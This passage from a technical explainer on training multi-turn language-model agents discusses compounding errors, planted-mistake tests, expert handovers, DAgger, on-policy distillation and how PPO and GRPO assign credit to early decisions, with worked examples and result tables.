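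An agent that does well when its history is clean may still do badly when its history contains mistakes. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on a set of problems correlated only moderately, at 0.52, with its accuracy after two planted mistakes. A developer therefore has to test an agent with planted mistakes to learn how they affect it.

A test should also separate new mistakes from old ones carried forward. Serval added 10 to one of the model's record numbers partway through the ledger. In all 20 runs, the numbering was still off by 10 about 16 to 20 steps later. The model kept adding 1 correctly, so the one error made every later line wrong. A score based only on the final numbers would make this look like a long series of errors. When each message included a reminder of the true number, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

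Real agents make similar errors, although the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and estimated that self-conditioning was involved in about 20 percent of those on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld. Without a controlled experiment, it is hard to know whether an agent repeated a mistake because it had seen that mistake before or because it still lacked the necessary knowledge.

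### Does RL or reasoning remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer. These models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history contained only wrong answers or only correct ones. The researchers suggest that RL may have trained the models for task success rather than for continuing the text. Or the models may benefit from starting afresh each turn, because the software deletes the previous turn's reasoning.

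Other results from the same paper favor the second explanation but don't prove it. The reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Models without this training also improved when the researchers showed them only the most recent turns, so RL isn't necessary for improvement. Writing out reasoning isn't enough on its own, since Gemma 3 models that did so still got worse as errors accumulated. But the Gemma 3 models' earlier reasoning stayed in the history, so they differed from the Qwen3 models in more than RL.

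Reasoning also helped with long calculations inside a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. Its reasoning version, R1, handled over 100, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. This test measures how long a model can work without error, not how it reacts to mistakes it has already made.

Newer tests show that incorrect solutions in the context can still make reasoning models less accurate. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 of these models incorrect drafts and told them to check the drafts before writing their own solutions. On ten hard competition problems, Qwen3-32B answered correctly in 65 percent of attempts with no draft, 41 percent after one wrong draft and 30 percent after two. This model is from the same family that was unaffected by its own mistakes in the running-sum task. With two drafts, GPT-5 fell only from 89 to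 86 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro from 99 to 95. Telling the models that the draft was wrong usually didn't restore their accuracy.

In the same study, the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 fell from 33 to 8 percent after two wrong drafts, so wrong drafts hurt models with quite different training. This may differ from the running-sum result because the models there could ignore their earlier answers, while these were told to examine the drafts. A software agent usually can't ignore its earlier turns, because they record which files it has changed.

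To test whether RL or a shorter history makes a model resist errors, a developer could train one copy of the model to reason by SFT and another by RL. Each copy would then be tested on planted errors twice, once with its earlier reasoning kept and once with it deleted. If only the RL copy resists the errors, RL explains the resistance. If both copies resist them once the earlier reasoning is deleted, the shorter history explains it.

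### Letting the expert take over midway

Planted errors show how the agent reacts to mistakes, but not whether the expert could still have rescued the run. To test this, the developer stops the agent partway and lets the expert continue. If the expert usually succeeds where the agent fails, the agent lacks the ability to recover. If the expert also fails, the damage is permanent or the task was too hard from the start. Comparing the expert's results when it takes over just before and just after a mistake shows roughly how much harm the mistake did, which is the quantity that the recoverability $u$ limits.

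The handover can also be reversed, with the agent taking over from the expert at step 50. If the agent then does well, the later steps aren't too hard for it, and its failures in its own runs must come from what it did earlier. If it fails, distribution shift isn't needed to explain why it does badly on long tasks.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a practical way to arrange such handovers for software agents. A student model starts the task, and at a random turn a stronger model takes over, with the student's full history but no indication of the switch. The paper uses the resulting runs as training data, but their success rates could also be used to test whether the student's errors compound.

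An agent's mistakes may be in its history, its environment or both. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two by freezing runs and handing them to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one experiment, the earlier agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. The new agent got 51 percent of the remaining entries right when given a note with no useful information, and 66 percent when the note described the mistake and gave the correct value. Rewriting the history to show the correct value lowered the share of correct entries from 50 to 44 percent, because the wrong value was still in the plan.

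In another experiment, the history showed that a change to a database had succeeded when it hadn't. The new agents completed 28 percent of the tasks, compared with 45 percent when the history showed a failure. A developer who removes errors from a software agent's history should also repair the files. Otherwise the agent may fail because its history doesn't match the files, and the test will underestimate how much a clean start helps. The running-sum test avoids this problem because it has no files or database to repair.

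### Retraining on corrected runs

The most demanding test is to collect the expert's corrections in situations the agent reached itself, add them to the training data and retrain. If distribution shift caused the failures, the gap between $e$ and $e'$ should shrink and success on long tasks should rise. If the gap shrinks but the agent still fails at long tasks, something other than distribution shift is limiting it.

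The retrained agent should be compared with one that received the same amount of new data from ordinary demonstrations. In the game experiment, retraining the model on situations it had reached itself reduced its disagreement with the teacher in those situations. But the retrained model had also seen more data in total, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra data alone.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used corrections to test whether action chunking helps robots by limiting compounding errors. If so, corrections should help most when the robot checks its camera images after every action, and the best number of actions between checks should fall toward one.

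In the main task, a simulated arm attaches a leg to a table. The policy took the latest two camera frames as input and carried out between 1 and 15 actions before taking new input. For each of five settings, a person marked where failed runs had gone wrong, and a scripted expert completed the runs from those points. The researchers added 40 of these corrections to the data, retrained the policy and repeated the process three times.

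The corrections reduced basic failures such as missing the hole, but barely changed the best number of actions between observations. Adding ordinary demonstrations had a clear effect only when data were scarce. The policy did best with four actions between observations when trained on 100 demonstrations from a simple expert, and with an observation before every action when trained on 200 or more.

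It mattered much more whether the expert used information the policy couldn't see. The simple expert reacted only to what the two frames showed. Another paused for a hidden number of steps and repeated some movements a hidden number of times, much as people do. A policy that sees two frames can't tell how long it has been pausing, so it may pause forever. Carrying out several actions before looking again gets it past the pause. Corrections didn't solve this, because the expert who supplied them also used hidden counts.

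Giving the policy a longer memory did solve the problem. When trained on human demonstrations, a policy with a memory of two frames did best with six actions between looks, while one with 16 or 20 frames did best with one or two. A real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle showed the same pattern. With two frames, it succeeded 50 percent of the time with two actions between looks and 75 percent with eight. With eight frames, it succeeded 90 percent of the time with two actions and 60 percent with eight. These results come from only 20 trials per setting.

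The study doesn't contradict the proof that chunking can prevent exponential growth in errors, and its result with 100 demonstrations fits that explanation. The corrective test covered only one simulated task, but it shows that an improvement from chunking isn't enough to conclude that errors were compounding.

### Telling the causes apart

A misspecified student and missing information are easy to confuse because in both cases the error rate stays high in situations the expert encounters, however many similar demonstrations the developer adds. A larger network can help a misspecified student, but it can't supply missing information, such as the calendar in the drinks shop or the earlier camera frames on the robot.

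The demonstrations may also lack examples of a model noticing and correcting its own mistakes. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a filter meant to shorten reasoning in SFT data. It cut the average number of phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me re-check" from 8.5 to 0.6 per example, which left few such corrections in the data.

Adding such corrections to the training data may not be enough. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) reports an experiment in which Kang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers corrected in the SFT data from zero to 100 percent. Llama 3.1 8B corrected its own wrong answers 5.0 percent of the time after training on data with none corrected, and 5.3 percent of the time after training on data with all corrected. A developer should therefore check that retraining has changed the agent's behavior.

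The table lists the results to expect if there is only one cause. There are often several in real agents, so it makes sense to change one thing at a time.

| Cause | Accuracy per step | Effect of a clean history and environment | Change that should help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | High in the expert's situations, lower in the agent's own at the same step | Accuracy recovers | Expert corrections in the agent's own situations |
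| Long-context decline | Falls with length in both sets of situations | Accuracy stays low late in the run | Shorter histories, or training on longer runs |
| Misspecified student | Limited even in the expert's situations, despite more demonstrations | Little change | A larger network, or an expert the student can represent |
| Information missing from the demonstrations | Limited where the expert relied on the missing information, despite more demonstrations of the same kind | Little change | Adding the missing information, such as earlier frames or removed corrections |

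## Correcting the copy on situations it reaches itself

When an agent fails because of distribution shift, its training data lack the right actions for the situations it gets itself into. A developer who still has access to the expert can ask for those actions. The expert must be able to give the right action in situations it would normally have avoided, but no reward is needed.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

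1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy do the task by itself.
3. For every situation it reaches, ask the expert what it would have done there. Record the answer, but don't carry it out.
4. Add these situations and answers to the data, and retrain the policy on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the policy that did best in validation.

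Suppose the bread shop's agent orders too little on Monday, so the shelf is nearly empty on Tuesday. The shopkeeper writes down 40 loaves as the right order for that shelf, but the agent's own order still goes through. Wednesday may start even worse, and the shopkeeper writes down the right order for that morning too. The next version of the agent trains on these orders, so its training data shows what to do when the shelf is nearly empty.

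DAgger can remove almost all of the loss in the three-state example. In the version where one correct action leads from C back to B, one round of DAgger adds that action to the training data. The copy that previously got all 100 steps wrong then gets only one wrong per run, even if it still makes its first mistake every time.

Ross and colleagues also let the expert make some of the decisions, chosen at random, in early rounds, because a poor policy wastes runs on situations that a better one would never reach. They report that letting the expert make decisions only in the first round often works best.

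### What DAgger guarantees and what it costs

A policy loses at most $ue'H$ compared with the expert, where $u$ is the recoverability and $e'$ is the policy's error rate in situations it reaches itself. Unlike plain cloning, DAgger controls $e'$, because each policy's errors on the newest data are errors in situations that the policy itself reached.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate of the single policy that would have done best on the data from all rounds. Retraining on all the data keeps the average error of the successive policies close to $\varepsilon$, and at least one of them must do at least as well as the average. That policy's total loss is at most $u\varepsilon H$ plus a constant. The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, but a deep network's loss isn't strongly convex in its weights, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover language models.

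For a deterministic expert that the learner can represent, Foster and colleagues state the guarantee after $n$ runs as

$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; uH\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $\lesssim$ means that constants are left out. (They write $\mu$ for $u$.) With reward at every step, 100 steps and $u = 5$, this is 20 times lower than the older, quadratic bound for cloning. But it is lower than Foster and colleagues' own bound for cloning with shared weights only if $u$ is below 1.

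DAgger helps more when the student can't represent the expert. With an error rate of 1 percent, 100 steps and $u = 5$, the worst-case loss is 100 for cloning and about 5 for DAgger. This comparison favors DAgger because it assumes the same error rate for both, while a small network that has to handle more kinds of situations may make more errors in each. That may be why DAgger also got worse as the networks shrank in the control tasks described earlier.

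The expert must answer once for every step of every run, so a thousand runs of 64 turns require 64,000 answers. In theory, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to $uH$ if each round contains unlimited runs, and to $u^2H^2$ if it contains only a few. These are worst-case figures, but they explain why DAgger is easier to use when the expert is a program rather than a person.

### DAgger for software agents

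Using a model as the expert can still take a lot of compute, because the model has to process the history again for every query, as Lauffer notes in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*. Unit tests also can't check a single answer directly, because they need a finished patch.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* describes a version of DAgger in which a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher's share falls during training. The teacher supplies an answer at every turn, whichever model acts, and the student trains on those answers.

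The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. The students trained on 2,338 software tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software bugs, the smaller student solved 27.3 percent with DAgger, compared with 22.9 percent with SFT on the teacher's successful runs. The larger student solved 29.8 percent with DAgger, compared with 23.4 percent for SFT.

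DAgger also seems to have reduced distribution shift. In its own runs, the smaller student's divergence from the teacher rose again to 0.126 late in SFT but stayed near 0.10 with DAgger.

### Letting the expert finish the run

With on-policy expert corrections, the handovers mentioned earlier, the expert takes over only once per run, and the student then trains on the expert's part. The history is therefore reread just once, and the run ends with a complete patch that unit tests can check.

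*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* tested the method on two students built from Qwen2.5-Coder. The 7-billion-parameter student had already trained on 5,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its expert was a 32-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter student had trained on 2,000 of Claude's runs, and its expert was Claude. The student handed over to the expert at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, wrote a patch and tested it.

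On a set of 2,308 tasks, 62 percent of the runs that Claude finished passed the tests, compared with 36 percent when the larger student worked alone. A better model could therefore still recover from many of the situations the student got into.

The researchers discarded every run that failed its unit tests, so the method uses a reward, but only to select data. They also discarded runs in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. Some of those runs had passed the tests, because an agent can repeat itself and still solve an easy task. The table shows the larger student's results on SWE-bench Verified.

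| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs included, but no filter for repetition | 36.4% |
| Corrected runs included, with training on the student's turns too | 31.8% |

The mix of 1,922 runs beat 3,000 full expert runs, so the corrections did more than add data. But the details of the filtering mattered about as much as the corrections. Training on the student's own turns removed nearly all of the gain, even though all of those runs succeeded. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks, the smaller student rose from 13.3 to 17 percent, but it scored 11 percent without the repetition filter.

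With equal amounts of data, later handovers seemed to help slightly more. Handovers in turns 0 to 6 gave a solve rate of 31.0 percent and those in turns 16 to 30 gave 32.6 percent, a difference of only 8 tasks out of 500.

The expert may not need to finish the run. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, training on short expert continuations, without filtering them for success, beat plain cloning on three benchmarks, including ALFWorld and a set of terminal tasks.

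### Recovery in longer demonstrations

Experts make mistakes too, and their recordings may already show how to recover. In terminal work, a command often fails before the expert finds one that works. These recoveries tend to come late in a recording, so a developer who cuts long recordings short to save computing time may remove them.

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 59,000 recorded runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. They cut the runs off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens and gave each resulting model eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

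| Cutoff in tokens | Successful attempts | Successes after a command error | Successes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 27 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that training on longer recordings teaches a model to recover from errors. The totals are weak evidence for this, because successes without any error rose at least as fast as recoveries. The results on one task, modernizing an old Fortran program, are stronger evidence. The build has to fail before the agent can repair it, so every success is a recovery. The model succeeded in two of eight attempts after training on the shortest recordings and seven of eight after training on the longest.

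Too much persistence also hurt performance. On a text-editor task, the model with the 8,000-token cutoff succeeded five times and averaged 13 turns per run. With a 16,000-token cutoff, it succeeded three times and averaged 23 turns. In another task, it often broke a working script while trying to fix a small formatting problem.

Dang and colleagues raised the number of successes from 110 to 126 by training in two stages, first on the 8,000-token recordings and then on the 16,000-token versions to which the model assigned the highest probability. They attribute much of the gain to the choice of recordings. But when they used every eligible recording in the second stage as a control, the model still had 123 successes, so most of the gain came from the two-stage schedule.

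### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own run and the teacher scores every token the student wrote. The teacher doesn't have to write anything. The usual loss adds up a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over these tokens:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x_{<i})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x_{<i})}{\pi^{E}(v\mid x_{<i})}\Big]$$

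Here $i$ runs over the tokens the student generated, $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, and $v$ runs over all the tokens the student could have generated at position $i$. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities agree.

Suppose a coding agent's next token can only be "edit" or "delete". The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss for this token is

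$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31$$

If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.04.

To save computation, many developers score only the token that the student wrote. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. If the student writes "delete", the penalty is $\ln(0.4/0.1)$, or about 1.39. If it writes "edit", the penalty is about −0.41, which works as a reward. The average penalty, weighted by the student's probability of writing each word, is again 0.31.

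The loss is called "reverse" because it is averaged using the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. It is therefore large when the student writes what the teacher wouldn't, but can stay small when the student leaves out what the teacher would write. If the teacher divides its probability equally between two good repairs, a student that always chooses the first has a loss of only 0.69. The log loss in SFT would be infinite, because the student gives the second repair a probability of zero. On-policy distillation can therefore make a student's output less varied.

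The method also needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Lauffer points out that most commercial interfaces don't provide them, whereas DAgger and expert corrections need only the teacher's text.

When a student can represent its expert, on-policy distillation may add nothing to SFT, as in the earlier mathematics experiments. In the software experiments with Qwen3, the smaller student trained with on-policy distillation solved 23.4 percent of tasks and the larger solved 26.2 percent, a little better than with SFT but worse than with DAgger. Progress was also slow at first. After 3,000 training samples, the student solved 13 of 100 test tasks, compared with 20 for DAgger. A weak student's early runs go wrong quickly, so many of the situations the teacher scores are already hopeless.

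Tool use can make this worse. In 800 runs, Zhong and colleagues found that wrong tool calls pushed the student's probabilities away from the teacher's much faster than mistakes in plain text did. The teacher's own predictions also became more uncertain and erratic, so its scores were a poorer guide for correcting the student after these errors.

Their remedy gives less weight to steps where the two models disagree more than they did at the start. If the average disagreement rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the weight falls to about 0.2. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, ordinary on-policy distillation averaged 36.3 percent on four mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, and the new version averaged 43.0. But the new version also included an RL loss, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

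Running tools for every new attempt also slows training. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a variant that reuses earlier interactions and makes no tool calls while the student trains. Each training step was at least four times faster, with no loss of accuracy.

### A controlled study of planning

It is hard to know what a language model has already learned from the internet, and so what a training method has added. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks.

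The tasks come from three invented domains: fantasy alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. The agent starts with some materials, a few of them useless, and has to make a target item by combining them in the right order. The recipes aren't in the prompt, so the model must have learned them in training. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, medium tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 or more. The agent may take up to 20 steps.

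In the first phase, the models learned from demonstrations, some of which stated the relevant recipes before each action while others contained only the actions. Stating the recipes raised success on long tasks by 46 percentage points, so copying produced an agent that planned ahead when the demonstrations included the planning.

A model trained only on short tasks solved 93 percent of new short tasks at least once in eight attempts, but less than 1 percent of middle-length tasks and no long ones. Being able to carry out each recipe wasn't enough for the model to chain them together. Adding 5 percent of the available middle-length demonstrations raised success on middle-length tasks to 52 percent. With all the short and middle-length demonstrations, the model still solved only 3 percent of long tasks. Adding 5 percent of the long demonstrations raised this to 11 percent, and adding half of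 them raised it to 79 percent.

The researchers then mixed in poor demonstrations, in which the agent picked materials without working out a recipe, often wrongly. Across all lengths and domains, the model succeeded in 79 percent of attempts with good demonstrations only, but in 26 percent with equal numbers of good and poor ones. With the mix, it succeeded on 68 percent of short tasks, 9 percent of middle-length tasks and 1 percent of long ones.

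Men and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. All-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole reason, because a constant error rate per step that gave 68 percent success on tasks of 1 to 5 steps would still give about 40 percent on tasks of 6 to 8. But longer tasks also require more complicated recipes, so the later steps may have been harder.

In the second phase, each model trained further on alchemy tasks of one length. One group of models used on-policy distillation from a teacher that solved every alchemy task, and the other used GRPO, an RL method that compares the final scores of several attempts at the same task. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts across all domains and lengths.

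| First-phase demonstrations | Before | After distillation on short / middle / long tasks | After GRPO on short / middle / long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3 | 77.6 / 77.9 / 78.2 | 79.4 / 79.0 / 79.2 |
| Half good, half poor | 26.1 | 42.7 / 41.4 / 41.3 | 36.2 / 39.6 / 38.5 |
| One third good, two thirds poor | 15.2 | 33.6 / 34.1 / 33.8 | 22.6 / 14.9 / 13.6 |

When all the demonstrations were good, neither method helped. When half were poor, both helped, and distillation did slightly better. When two thirds were poor, distillation more than doubled the success rate regardless of how long the training tasks were, but GRPO helped only when it trained on short ones. Nearly every attempt at the longer tasks failed, so GRPO had almost nothing to compare.

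Distillation loses its advantage in the middle row if a task counts as solved when at least one of eight attempts succeeds. By that measure, GRPO solved 53 to 55 percent of tasks and distillation 46 to 48 percent. The distilled models succeeded more often per attempt, but their attempts were less varied.

Distillation also helps students on tasks outside the teacher's subject. In a related experiment, an alchemy teacher that scored zero on livestock tasks raised a student's success rate on middle-length livestock tasks from 35 to 53 percent. The student presumably learned a way of planning from it rather than livestock recipes.

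Men and colleagues next trained a second teacher on different alchemy recipes for the same target items. This teacher also succeeded every time. They then used each teacher to train the student whose first-phase demonstrations were half poor. Before this training, the student had succeeded in 13 percent of attempts at middle-length alchemy tasks. Its success rate rose to 42 percent with the teacher that shared its recipes, but fell to 6 percent with the other teacher.

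The second teacher gave low probabilities to correct steps from recipes it hadn't learned, so the student was penalized for taking them. At first the student improved as it learned the teacher's general way of planning. Later, training damaged what it had learned about its own recipes without fully replacing it, and its performance collapsed. In the other two domains, where the teacher's recipes didn't interfere as directly, the student finished better than it started.

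A developer therefore shouldn't choose a teacher by its success rate alone. The study's setup favors distillation in one respect, because its teachers were perfect at their own tasks and real teachers aren't. Men and colleagues also found very few runs in which a student made a mistake and still succeeded. They recommend adding examples that start from a mistake, which DAgger and expert corrections produce.

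### What the expert's answers leave out

The expert gives the right action but not how much a wrong one would lose. In the drinks shop, demand doesn't depend on the agent's orders, so DAgger would collect the same mornings as the original recordings. A copy without a calendar would still keep ordering 10 cases and losing $4,000.

On-policy distillation also ignores how much money each mistake loses. Suppose a teacher gives a probability of 0.001 to ordering 30 cases on an ordinary morning, and the same to ordering 10 before a holiday. A student that is equally likely to make either mistake gets the same penalty for both, although the first wastes $20 and the second loses $800. Comparing the profit when the expert takes over just before a mistake with the profit when it takes over just after would show how much the mistake loses, but this requires measuring profit, which is a reward.

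The expert's answers also don't show the student how to do better than the expert. DAgger's guarantee limits how far the student falls below the expert, and a student that always agrees with the expert earns the same reward. Random mistakes are a partial exception, because a student can learn the expert's usual action without the mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* uses this idea to explain why on-policy distillation often beats SFT in practice, even though cloning can be optimal in theory. In its model, the student sees only a noisy version of the expert but tries to earn the reward the expert would earn without the noise.

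The agent does, however, learn the shopkeeper's consistent mistakes. If the shopkeeper never orders ice cream before a hot weekend, every answer repeats that mistake, and the agent learns to make it too, losing the same 200 euros each time.

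## Training on rewards: how credit reaches early decisions

An agent trained on profit can learn to order ice cream before hot weekends even though the shopkeeper never does. For that to happen, it has to place such an order by chance now and then, and the training algorithm, usually a policy gradient method, has to connect the weekend's takings with Thursday's order.

### The policy gradient

With $p_\theta(\tau)$ as the probability that the policy produces run $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ as the run's total reward, the RL objective is

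$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest. For any positive function, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out, which leaves

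$$\textbf{RL:}\quad \nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\Big]$$

A developer can estimate this without a model of how customers behave, by letting the agent run the shop several times and averaging over the runs. Training pushes each action in a run toward higher probability, with a strength set by the run's total reward.

The gradient of the SFT objective has the same form:

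$$\textbf{SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^{E}}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} 1\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\Big]$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the runs come from the expert, and every action has a weight of 1, whether it avoids a loss of $800 before a holiday or $20 on an ordinary morning. In RL, the weight depends on the reward, and the algorithms below differ mainly in how they calculate the weight.

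### Removing what the action could not affect

An order on day 40 can't change the profit of days 1 to 39, so those profits only add noise to its weight. Most algorithms therefore use the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from the current step onward. They also subtract a baseline $b(s_h)$, a number that depends on the state but not on the action:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} - b(s_h)\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\Big]$$

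The baseline doesn't change the average update. It pushes every action in proportion to that action's probability, and these pushes cancel out because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1.

Subtracting a baseline can greatly reduce the noise, however. In the earlier ice cream example, ordering had a value of 800 euros and skipping a value of 600, and the policy chose each half the time. Suppose a single weight controls the probability of ordering through the logistic formula. The gradient of the log-probability is $+0.5$ for ordering and $-0.5$ for skipping. Without a baseline, a run with ordering contributes $800 \times 0.5 = 400$, and a run with skipping contributes $600 \times (-0.5) = -300$. The average is 50, but no single run comes close to it. With a baseline of 700, both kinds of run contribute 50.

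A good baseline is the average reward still to come from that state. The difference in brackets then estimates the action's advantage, and training makes the action more likely in proportion to how much better the run went than expected.

The reward-to-go helps the shop's agent much more than it helps most language-model agents, which get a single score at the end. For them, the reward-to-go is the same at step 1 and at step 64. Some algorithms discount later rewards, which gives early decisions less credit just because they are early. With a factor of 0.95 per step, the first of 50 steps gets only 8 percent of the final reward. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Environmental Feedback* that discounting still doesn't distinguish the steps by what they contributed.

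### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the baseline. The critic reads the text so far and predicts the reward still to come, $V(s)$. If the final score is 0 or 1, this prediction is the chance of success. The simplest way to use it is to credit each step with the change in the prediction, plus any reward at that step:

$$\delta_h = r_h + V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h)$$

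Suppose the critic estimates a coding agent's chance of success at 40 percent before it opens a file, 70 percent after it finds the bug there, and 10 percent after it deletes a settings file. Each action's credit is the change in this estimate, so opening the file gets $+0.3$ and deleting the settings file gets $-0.6$, whatever the final result. Early decisions therefore get their own credit, but its accuracy depends on the critic's estimates.

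PPO usually combines several of these changes:

$$\hat A_h = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{h+l}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0$, the estimate uses no predictions beyond the next one. With $\lambda=1$ and no discounting, the predictions in between cancel out, leaving the reward-to-go minus $V(s_h)$. A higher $\lambda$ makes the estimate depend less on the critic's mistakes and more on luck later in the run.

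The "proximal" part of PPO limits how far the policy moves before it makes new attempts. If $w$ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent took it, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(w\hat A,\ \text{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it has become 20 percent more probable.

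Zhang notes that an accurate critic is hard to train for language models, since it has to turn thousands of tokens into one reliable number. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, does without one. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the group's average score is the baseline:

$$\hat A_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R(\tau_j)$$

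Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the scores. Every token the model wrote in run $i$ then gets the same advantage, $\hat A_i$.

### Four runs of one task

Suppose a coding agent attempts the same repair four times. Two runs succeed, so the average score is 0.5.

| Run | What the agent does | Score | Credit for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the error log, fixes the right file, runs the tests | 1 | +0.5 |
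| 2 | Reads the error log, edits the wrong file, undoes the edit, fixes the right file | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Reads the error log, fixes the right file, deletes a settings file | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Reads the error log, lists the folder, edits the wrong file | 0 | −0.5 |

Reading the log gets $+0.5$ twice and $-0.5$ twice. These cancel out, as they should for a step that all four runs share. But GRPO penalizes listing the folder, a harmless step, because the agent did it only in a run that failed for another reason. Run 3's correct repair also gets $-0.5$. In run 2, editing the wrong file gets as much credit as the repair that made up for it.

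With enough groups, these errors average out. The agent will also list the folder in successful runs, and deleting the settings file will keep turning up in failures. GRPO therefore does assign credit, but through correlations across many runs rather than by examining any one of them. (If all four runs had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the agent would have learned nothing from them.)

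### Branching from one situation

A more precise method is to return to one situation and try different actions there. Suppose the developer saves the state right after the agent reads the log. Action A is to open the file named in the log, and action B is to search the web for the error message. The agent then continues to the end of the task eight times after each action.

Six of the eight continuations after A succeed, as do two of the eight after B, so the estimated values are 0.75 and 0.25. If the policy chooses A and B equally often, the average is 0.5, so A has an advantage of $+0.25$ and B has an advantage of $-0.25$. The agent still makes mistakes later, but they affect both estimates and partly average out.

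The comparison took 16 continuations for one decision. Repeating it at every turn of a 64-turn run would take as many turns as 520 complete runs, even though continuations from late turns are short. The estimates would still be rough, because with eight continuations per action, the advantage of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.11. Halving that error takes four times as many continuations.

VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, uses continuations like these in place of PPO's critic when training models on mathematics. To start a continuation in mathematics, the developer only has to give the model its partial solution again, but for software agents, the developer also has to restore files and running programs. A trained critic can avoid much of this work. According to the survey, AgentPRM, which trains a critic to value whole turns, reported eight times better sample efficiency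 than labeling turns by continuation.

Saved text isn't always enough to compare two actions, as Zhang proves with a small example. In an agent version of this example, the agent chooses between two servers, north and south, by following a status signal that the log doesn't record. Every call succeeds. North may always work while south works only when the signal points to it, or it may be the other way round. The logs are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the logs can tell which server is better. Restoring the real state and calling the other server would settle it.

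### AggreVaTe: letting the expert finish

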